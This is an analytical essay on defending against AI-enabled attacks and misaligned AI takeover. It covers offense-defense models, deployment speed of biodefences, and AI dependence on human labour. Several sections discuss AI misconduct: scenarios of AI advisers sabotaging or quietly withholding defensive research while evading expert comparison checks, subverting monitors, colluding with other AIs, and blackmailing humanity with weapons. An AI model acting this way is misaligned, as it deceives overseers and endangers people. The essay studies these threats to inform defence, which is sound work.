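Attackers can often choose where to strike, while defenders have to protect every place that matters. If a country has 100 power stations and each has a 99% chance of being secure, there is a 63% chance that at least one is open to attack. That is enough for a group that wants to damage any one of them, but a group that had to disable twenty at once to black out the country would almost certainly fail.

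A virus with an R0 of 3 dies out if defences cut transmission by more than two-thirds, so clean air can stop an epidemic even if some buildings are untreated. Attackers therefore gain much less from finding a single gap than they do in computer security.

A misaligned AI attempting a takeover would have to overcome many defences, but it could choose among many weapons. For example, Kokotajlo writes that a French power grid that superintelligent hackers can't break into might prevent an instant defeat, but France would still have to beat the AI's army of robots and drones. Blocking one weapon is worthwhile mainly if the AI's alternatives are slower, more visible or less certain to work.

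AI helps defenders most with work that many copies of a model can do cheaply. Thousands of copies can inspect a country's software at the same time. They can also plan a ventilation upgrade for every school, but people still have to visit each school to install it.

### When more investment favours defence

AI lets attackers and defenders do more with the same money, as if both had larger budgets. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who benefits when both sides invest more. It compares the problem to building a wall along a border. An invader can walk round a wall that covers only half the border, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

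They then model the search for flaws in software. A system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each searching at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the average number is:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws, when both sides put in the same effort.

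| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and after that the defender benefits. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, the defender has found so many that the attacker finds few the defender has missed. A defender who finds every flaw is safe however hard the attacker searches.

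AI tools may already be good enough to reach the second half of this curve. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, AI found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both use similar AI models.

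But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, even though AI is now writing new code very quickly. It also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, although machines that never receive the patch remain vulnerable.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also objects that defenders will benefit only if companies invest. An attacker who spends a little will beat a defender who spends nothing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's NCSC thinks defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. Organisations with little money and old computer systems are the least able to keep up, so better AI may only make their attackers stronger.

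Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern, with attackers gaining first and defenders later, when four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough money, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less money, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship under attack is worse off when both sides spend more. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of interceptors hit, one missile in ten gets through. The ship then takes one hit from ten missiles and ten hits from a hundred.

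Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest a distinction between medicines and general barriers. A vaccine resembles an interceptor because it usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones. If AI lets an attacker design twelve pathogens as easily as one, defenders may need twelve vaccines. A good respirator filters out all twelve, and a country needs only a limited number of respirators. As AI makes pathogens easier to design, barriers such as filters should therefore lose less of their value than medicines do.

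Attackers probably have the advantage in biology for now. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites one study for this conclusion and for the warning that AI might increase the advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) suggest in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that defence would be difficult even with a superior AI. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which extra effort on both sides helps the attacker while defences are few. Countries have installed so few biological defences that they are still at that stage.

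### How quickly do organisations take up AI?

AI can speed up a defence only if regulators, manufacturers and building owners use it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Health care has been slower, and AI that matches doctors at diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, changes to clinics and training before it is widely used. They also report that a new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build.

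Germicidal lamps and pathogen sensors are more like medical devices than coding assistants, because a mistake could hurt people and many institutions have to agree to their use. If they took as long to deploy as diagnostic AI, a product that works today would be deployed at or after the end of the three-year window.

Experts disagree about whether such delays will shrink. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect its transformative effects to unfold over decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan describes speed limits at every stage, from inventing a method to changing organisations, laws and habits. He compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little at first, when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their factories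 around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, and AI agents can now do far more of a job without help. Their essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* offers more lasting evidence. It describes a forecast for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The forecast was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Someone can therefore predict AI's abilities well and still misjudge what people will do with them.

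*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), however, describes the argument that advanced AI might remove obstacles to its own adoption. Such AI could adapt to each organisation and learn on the job, as a new employee does, so the organisation would have to change less. The paper calls the current evidence mixed. It cites Danish research that found that AI had almost no effect on the wider economy by early 2024, but the AI of that time couldn't adapt and learn like this, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of newer systems.

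There is strong evidence, such as the 11-day rewrite of Bun, that AI speeds up whole stages of software work, but much less evidence that it does so for approval, manufacturing and construction. In May 2025 the FDA quoted one of its scientists as saying that an AI tool let him finish review tasks in minutes instead of three days. Such a tool can't speed up approval by the same factor, because reviewers still have to wait for trial results. The Bundibugyo vaccine took as long to reach its efficacy trial as the COVID-19 vaccines had, despite six years of progress in AI.

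If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, slow adoption would delay an AI takeover, because fewer institutions, factories and weapons would depend on AI. It would do much less to delay a terrorist attack, because only the terrorist group has to adopt AI to attack, while defenders may need thousands of hospitals, schools and water companies to adopt it.

### Could an economy full of robots fit out the buildings?

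Buterin argues that if AI can transform the landscape with factories and solar farms by 2030, it can speed up manufacturing and installation as well as research. This addresses the weakness in the first calculation. Suppose AI makes all three ten times faster and approval still takes 12 months. The 60-month deployment then takes about 17 months, most of it spent on approval. If regulators also halved the approval time, deployment would take about 11 months.

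In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028, about 18 months before the attack, so a 17-month programme that started then would barely finish in time.

Installing lamps in America's millions of commercial buildings would require the agreement of many owners, and someone would have to schedule the work around lessons, patients and customers. Covering a prairie with solar panels is easier in this respect, because the prairie may have a single owner and nobody living on it. Robots don't make agreement or scheduling faster unless governments give them permission to enter the buildings.

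Kokotajlo argued in his post that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, defended part of Buterin's case in a comment under the post. He replied that large physical projects and an AI takeover would both take years, so six months seemed a small delay. Whether he is right depends partly on how long regulators take. If the 17-month programme began six months late, it would still be waiting for approval at the time of the attack in *AI 2027*. With the same delay, the 11-month version would finish about a month before the attack.

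In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected that people seldom build defences in advance even when they can. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of "AI-induced psychosis", meaning delusions that chatbot conversations encourage, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even COVID-19 hadn't led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, let alone to invest massively in fast defences.

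He slightly overstates the second example. In May 2025 the American government ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research. But that was more than five years after the pandemic began, and the order restricted research but did not install any filters. The governments that ordered hardly any reusable respirators after 2020 are better evidence for his view, because the respirators already existed and were cheap.

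The year-2000 repairs are the best evidence against his view. Governments and companies spent heavily to prevent failures that mostly hadn't happened yet. But they had a fixed deadline and knew their own computers were at risk, whereas people preparing for an AI attack don't know when it will come or whether it will affect them.

Yudkowsky's objection in effect adds an initial stage in which people decide to act. If a government takes two years to place an order, an 11-month programme takes 35 months, and faster robots can save very little of that time. Buterin shows that a rich, automated economy could afford to protect its buildings, but whether it would depends on choices people make before anyone has been hurt.

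### Which defences can wait for an attack?

Late decisions do less harm if a defence still works when people start it after the first attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort defences by where they act in the chain of events that leads to harm from AI. In this chain, developers create a capability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects.

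Society can intervene in the last three steps without changing the AI itself. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder, defence prevents the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider effects. If the initial harm from an engineered virus is the start of an epidemic, then screening orders for synthetic DNA is avoidance, clean air that keeps R below 1 is defence, and a vaccine is remedy.

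Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it works. They can start the cycle after seeing the harm or in anticipation of it. A response that starts after the harm can be very slow. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but England didn't ban smoking in indoor workplaces until 2007.

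A defence's place in the chain doesn't determine when people must begin work on it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even preparations for recovery begin before the failure. A simple test is whether people could finish the remaining work after the alarm and before the harm becomes irreversible. With three-day sequencing and no extra air cleaning, the hypothetical virus in earlier sections reached a million new cases per round about 30 days after the alarm. The table uses those 30 days as the limit.

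| Protection | Type | What can wait for the alarm | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Avoidance | Nothing, for that attack | The whole system |
| Clean air in most public buildings | Defence | Switching on lamps and filters | Research, manufacture and installation |
| Home-made box-fan filters | Defence | Building them | Instructions, and parts in the shops |
| Reusable respirators | Defence | Putting them on | Manufacture, and storage near the users |
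| Vaccine | Remedy | Designing it for the new virus | Factories and trial networks, though even a 100-day vaccine would miss the limit |
| Offline copies of computer data | Remedy | Restoring the systems | Making and testing the copies |

Most of these defences require some slow work that people have to finish in advance and some quick work that can wait until there is a warning. A government that doubts the danger could pay for research, approval and a stockpile but postpone the disruption of installing everything, which would be cheaper than full deployment. This works only if installation is quick, as with portable filters, and someone detects the attack early.

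After a terrorist attack that killed thousands, the survivors could learn from it and prepare for the next one. DNA screening introduced then would still be useful. Bernardi and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could cause permanent damage before society has adapted. The extreme case would be a successful AI takeover, after which people might never get another chance to learn and prepare. Defences against a takeover have to be ready beforehand, although a failed attempt or a smaller incident might provide a warning.

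Bernardi et al. and Pilz et al. both suggest using the best AI for defence before similar models become widely available, a period Toner calls the adaptation buffer. A 12-month buffer might give software companies time to fix most of the flaws in their products, but the 37-month deployment described at the start of this section would still have 25 months to go.

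## Could a hostile AI prevent the defences from being built?

Governments are slow to install protective technology even when nobody opposes it. A misaligned AI that planned to attack people would have a reason to oppose it, and might already be advising the government, designing the equipment and running the factories.

### Buterin's three conditions

Buterin writes that his defences could save more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions:

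1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and the hostile AI does not control all of them.
2. The hostile AI cannot hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them at once.
3. The hostile AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

He thinks secure code could meet the second condition and personal AI advisers could help meet the third, but that the first could go either way. Countries already differ in how centrally they run their police, and AI may force them all to rebuild their security forces. Governments might get lazy and all depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or they might combine local and open-source technology. That choice still seems open. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*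 argues that the balance of power between AI companies and the American state is unpredictable, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026.

In *AI 2027*, the third condition fails first, and the other two then fail almost automatically. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and trades favours rather than brainwashing them, and the scenario would still make sense if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials ignore the few people who warn about it, partly because earlier fears about AI-made bioweapons had come to nothing. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they give it a larger role in the armed forces, so it can control the country's defences without hacking them.

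Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher who commented under Kokotajlo's post, suggested that the American military could use AI from several companies, so that no single system controlled every unit. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces so that they would withstand even the misalignment of all OpenBrain's AIs. He doesn't expect it to, because that would slow the country down in its race with China, officials in the story have already decided that the AI is safe, and the AI would lobby against it. Only the first reason applies before a superhuman AI exists, so governments would probably find it easier to spread their contracts among several suppliers now than later.

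### Would there be a trustworthy rival?

Kokotajlo accepts that a trustworthy rival AI could block any particular attack, but he expects the leading companies to buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while progress was fastest and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he thinks the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would by itself put a company more than three months behind.

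Three months could be an enormous gap. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027. At that rate, a company three months behind would lack 13 years of progress at the old pace.

So far, power has not become as concentrated as Kokotajlo fears. In late 2026, Amodei estimated that the leading American companies were mostly within a few months of each other. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* leaves open whether one actor will dominate advanced AI or several will compete. But a close race today is weak evidence that the race would stay close if progress became much faster. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described a worst case in which one sudden discovery lets whoever makes it find all the other improvements first and take over everything.

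Having several companies helps less if they all make the same mistake. The alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out in another comment that even hundreds of companies would be training AIs with similar methods and data. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of producing a trustworthy AI. If their chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all succeed or fail together, that chance is only 30%.

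Several misaligned AIs might also cooperate against people and divide the gains, as Finnveden expects. Davidson asked why they wouldn't deal with people instead. An AI that changed sides could expose the others, and people could offer it a reward backed by law, which AIs plotting a coup can't offer each other. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and thought the AIs might arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not be.

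### Could the AI build the defences badly?

Demski's main objection was that advanced defences would have to come from the best AIs, which in the scenario all belong to one coalition. If a defence might block the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, similarly argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have an incentive to do biodefence work badly.

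Kokotajlo raised the same problem with Buterin's imagined wearable device, which would print and inject medicines to protect people from any infection. Davidson replied that an AI might struggle to withhold such inventions without giving itself away. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make this much effort, and he was unsure how much the effort would help.

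Comparing the AI's list with the experts' would miss a careful saboteur, because an honest AI's list would also differ from theirs. Suppose about 30 of a trustworthy AI's 50 ideas would typically appear on the experts' list too. If a hostile AI left out only the three that could stop its takeover, 27 would match, which wouldn't look odd. The experts would notice the gap only if they already knew which three mattered. They also couldn't notice a missing idea that no human would have thought of. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 does most alignment research properly and holds back only on the small part that might solve the problem or expose its scheming.

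Kokotajlo answered Davidson with a comparison to OpenAI. Many people don't want one company to gain unaccountable power, and outside experts could list the ten best ways to prevent it. He wrote that OpenAI is quite possibly doing none of the ten, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because people don't agree on what it ought to be doing. An AI could likewise fund showy defensive projects and neglect the few that would work.

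Neglect of this kind is already common without any AI causing it. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* says that too few projects use AI to build technologies that favour defence. If an AI adviser neglected biodefence for another three years, its behaviour would look much like that of governments since the pandemic.

Finnveden objected that a company's staff have far more power over their AI than the public has over OpenAI. He thought that if everyone at OpenBrain wanted these defences and ran Davidson's checks, it would make a substantial difference. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried. They therefore disagree mainly about whether the people in charge will be suspicious. Kokotajlo is probably right about an AI that has already won the leaders' trust, and Davidson's checks are more promising for an earlier,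 weaker AI.

People could make it harder for a hostile AI adviser to block defences by deciding what they need before they start consulting it. *The four pillars*, for example, proposes a stockpile of 30 million respirators. If a government had already published an order for them, a hostile AI would have to argue for cancelling the order, which would be more conspicuous than never suggesting it. More openness from AI companies would also help. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo called for companies to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, so that outsiders could spot unsafe practices. This is part of his group's plan for a slowdown, but the group gives that plan or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

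### Defences that people can check for themselves

Sabotage is much harder when people can easily tell a good product from a bad one. A technician can test a respirator by comparing the number of particles inside and outside the mask, without knowing anything about who designed it. If a hostile AI ran the factory and made 1% of the respirators faulty, testing 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. A larger share of faulty respirators would do more damage but would also be easier to detect.

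A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI might invent a virus that one kind of filter couldn't stop, and then sell everyone that filter. This would be difficult with a HEPA filter, which traps particles whatever they contain. Manufacturers rate these filters at roughly the particle size they catch least well, so a virus would not get through just by being smaller. Viliam also suggested that the AI could make preparing for disasters seem foolish, which is more worrying because it would work against every kind of filter. The machine around the filter can also be a weakness. A hacker could turn off a fan through its internet connection, so a fan with only a mechanical switch is safer.

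Complex software is much harder to check by testing. Suppose an AI hides an instruction that disables a program when the program receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion random numbers every second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it. Formal verification could rule out such an instruction if the specification covered it. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof checker, or people's misunderstanding of what the proof meant. That is a good reason to keep both the checker and the specification short, though nobody can be sure this would be enough.

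| Defence | How people could check it | What a hostile AI might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators and filters | Count particles on both sides | Talk buyers out of ordering them |
| Germicidal lamps | Measure the light | Choose a virus that resists it |
| Pathogen sequencing | Add harmless test sequences without warning | Recognise the tests and hide only real results |
| Vaccines | Run trials with volunteers | Release a pathogen they don't cover |
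| Formally verified software | Read the specification and run a separate checker | Exploit whatever the specification leaves out |
| Personal AI advisers | No reliable test yet | Give slightly slanted advice |

Buterin's answer to persuasion therefore depends on the defence that is hardest to check. Kokotajlo notes that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and that American leaders wouldn't trust OpenBrain's Chinese competitor to advise them. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, commented that being able to tell by 2028 whether an AI is trustworthy matters more than being able to build a trustworthy one of roughly human ability.

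### What changes if people build early

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people should start now on the things AI will be least able to speed up later, and named stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as a prime candidate. She hopes for a period when AIs can help a great deal with defence but are not yet uncontrollable, and thinks it might last about a year by default. She thinks companies will most likely fail to move enough AI labour from building better AI to safety work during that period because they fear falling behind, and this worries her more than sabotage.

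Early deployment also makes the AI's task harder, because it would have to get rid of equipment that people already own. In *AI 2027*, the attack comes about two and a half years after people lose their last plausible chance of control. Respirator cartridges made in 2027 with a five-year storage life would still be usable then, and so would many far-UVC lamps that ran only during working hours. Owners of air cleaners would need to store spare filters, because the AI might control the factories that supply yearly replacements.

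Software stays secure only if its owners install updates as people find new flaws, and from 2028 a hostile AI might be writing those updates. Disconnected systems with manual controls would stay secure longer, but they wouldn't stop an AI that had legitimate access to everything else.

A drawback of starting early is that the AI has longer to study the defences. It could prepare a weapon that the defences don't stop, or use drones to attack the people they protect. Buterin makes the more modest argument that having to find a way around the defences might deter the AI.

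### Would a good chance of failure deter an attack?

Buterin hopes that an AI in a powerful position would not attempt an attack that was likely to fail, even partially. The same reasoning can apply to human attackers. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats resilience as a means of deterrence in American biosecurity.

The argument depends on what the AI would have if it didn't attack. If total control is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attack 0, and living alongside people v, the AI gains by attacking only when its chance of success, p, is greater than v. An AI that runs much of the economy might put v at 0.8, so defences that cut its chance of success from 95% to 70% would deter it. An AI that expects people to shut it down next month might put v at 0.05, and would attack even with a 10% chance of success.

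The AI Futures Project's later scenario about competing AIs describes something close to the second case. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, estimate their chance of taking over at 10%. But a trustworthy American AI is about to overtake them and waiting would weaken their position, so they push the world towards war, and Iran attacks a data centre. When the United States responds with restraint, the two AIs offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. They back the offer with the threat of biological and conventional weapons, and the American side accepts.

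This story can't show how a real AI would behave, but it does reveal a gap in Buterin's argument, because an AI that can't win outright might still use its weapons for blackmail. Filters and respirators would help here too, since a virus that kills fewer people is a weaker threat. Such AIs might also accept more risk than people would, because in the story they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they value controlling whole galaxies more than most people would.

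An AI in a strong position could also wait until p rises, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. Defences might therefore postpone an attack without preventing it, and the extra time helps only if people can use it, for example to discover that the AI is misaligned and shut it down. If they had a 20% chance of doing so each year, three more years would give them a 49% chance. In *AI 2027* they have almost no chance after 2027, because Agent-5 has subverted the system that monitors it.

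Kokotajlo also doubts that surviving the first attack would be enough, because countries such as France, his example, would still have to beat the AI's army. In the scenario, factories are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If that rate doubled each year, they would make about 30 million more by the middle of 2030, compared with France's roughly 200,000 active military personnel.

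Lamps and respirators would not help against that army. But they could keep most people alive after the first attack, and the survivors might then be able to resist or bargain. Their bargaining power would depend on whether the AI still needed human workers to run its factories and power stations.

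## How long will AI depend on human workers and supply chains?

An AI that needs people to run its power stations can't kill everyone without shutting itself down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long this dependence will last. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She thinks the number will more likely than not reach zero within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

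### Why an AI might wait

AI runs on chips, and people supply the electricity, cooling and repairs they need. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running and could no longer pursue its goals. It therefore has a reason to wait until it is self-sufficient, meaning that it could maintain and replace its power supply, chips and machines without human workers. In the meantime, people could install defences or discover that the AI is misaligned.

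In Scientific American, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's research on how AI might cause human extinction. The team concluded that an AI would have to intend to cause extinction, control dangerous physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without that support because it would still have to kill the survivors after society began to collapse.

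According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down.

### From quartz to a running data centre

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines self-sufficiency with a thought experiment. If every human being suddenly dropped dead, could the AIs keep making copies of themselves indefinitely? Making and running a single new chip would involve at least six stages:

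1. Miners dig up quartz, the source of silicon. Manufacturers also need exceptionally pure quartz for the crucibles in which they melt the silicon, and much of it comes from around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. A hurricane stopped production there in 2024.
2. Factories purify the silicon, grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into wafers.
3. A chip factory builds up the circuits in hundreds of steps over about three months. For the most advanced chips it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts.
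4. Other factories test the chip, join it to memory chips and mount it in a server.
5. Construction crews put up a data centre and connect it to a power supply. The large transformers alone can take years to arrive.
6. Technicians replace failed parts, while crews elsewhere maintain the power stations and lines.

Every stage of the supply chain has its own suppliers, and robots that replaced the workers would also need factories and spare parts. Lee points out that the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the job that its machines can't.

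But an AI wouldn't need all six stages immediately. Suppose it controls a million chips, needs only 10,000 to keep itself running, and loses a fifth of its working chips each year. It could last about 20 years without making a new one. Old chips may fail faster than that, and pumps and fans will probably wear out sooner. Still, power and repairs are the urgent needs, and an AI that had secured them could spend years learning to run a chip factory.

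### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He has seen delivery robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where they were carrying lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind the robots has grown a great deal since, but they still aren't everywhere.

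He thinks humanoid robots' hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and that their bodies wear out. A motor in a robot's elbow might fail after a week, whereas a person can work for decades and a cut finger heals by itself. Cotra thinks poor control software limits the robots more than poor bodies do, so better AI would make existing machines much more useful.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. In her essay, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay automation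 within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AI is good enough.

Her argument is stronger for chip factories than for their thousands of small suppliers, which have less to gain from automating their last few jobs. She relies on general-purpose robots to fill those jobs, so the answer again depends on how good the robots are and how fast factories can make them.

### How fast could a robot economy grow?

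In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

*AI 2027* starts the same way. In 2028, displaced workers move in large numbers to special economic zones, where they build robot factories while Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The AI Futures Project estimates that this economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, and sooner while it could trade with the human economy. Part of its evidence is that car factories produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year.

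In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from better data. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumed that machines did all the work using 2017 production methods. Output could then double about once a year, or in under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows more slowly largely because nobody can manufacture workers, so there is little point in building factories without people to staff them.

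Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

A growth model from RAND gives a much lower estimate, in which AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy would double in about 12 years instead of 35. The two results are hard to compare because Binder deliberately measures physical output rather than its value in money. He also assumes full automation from the outset, so his calculation shows how fast a fully automated economy could grow but doesn't predict when one will exist.

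Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a good reason to expect rapid growth, but a weaker reason to expect self-sufficiency, because an AI running that economy would still depend on people for the remaining tasks. It could command a very large robot army years before it could survive without human workers such as electricians.

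### What robots do in 2026

Factories already use many robots, most of them arms that repeat a programmed movement. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate the number doubles every eight years.

Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026).

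These counts are unreliable. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese figure of more than 40,000.

Few of the robots do the kind of work that would keep an AI running. According to Counterpoint data reported by Yang (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehousing (5%). Some now work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and at a Beijing conference in August one demonstrated how to inspect a power facility. Binder notes that robots can fold laundry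 and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Repairing a pump in a flooded basement is much harder, and Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

### Ten doublings to a billion robots

Suppose there were 1 million robots that could do most human manual work. Reaching 1 billion would take ten doublings (a 1,024-fold increase), which would take 10 years if the number doubled every year, or 2.5 years if it doubled every quarter.

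If 32 million workers keep today's AI running, replacing them would take at most 32 million equally capable robots, which is five doublings from one million. A robot running around the clock could work the hours of about four people, so 8 million might be enough.

| Doubling time | 1 million to 8 million | 1 million to 32 million | 1 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 15 months | 2.5 years |
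| 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Wear, such as the elbow problems Lee describes, can make these doubling times much longer. Suppose a million robots can build another million in a year, but half of the original ones break beyond repair in that time. The total then grows by only 50% a year, and reaching a billion takes 17 years instead of 10. If all of the original robots broke, the total would never grow.

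Factories and parts also limit robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes 6–9 months in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming none are used for anything else. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

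Denain and Rivière think that if a sudden leap in robots' abilities created huge demand at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. *AI 2027* describes production reaching 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028, two years earlier. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the robots in *AI 2027* need not be humanoid, and Denain and Rivière don't account for superintelligent managers or robots that build robots. Still, their figures suggest that an AI that had to rely on human engineers would probably not have 32 million capable humanoids until after 2030.

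### When dependence doesn't protect people

AI's dependence on human workers and supply chains doesn't restrain terrorists. A group that wants to release a virus doesn't need AI to keep working afterwards, so the slow growth of robot production doesn't add to the time available to prepare for misuse.

Dependence on people also wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care whether it kept running. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself because survival helps it get everything else it wants. A real AI might have a goal that it could complete in a day, and so have no need to survive longer. It might also overestimate its robots, kill everyone, and break down a year later because it couldn't replace a part.

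The most serious exception is an AI that keeps its human workers. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did key physical tasks. The AI could pay them, deceive them about its purpose or threaten them. In *AI 2027*, workers come to the special economic zones voluntarily, for the high salaries. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

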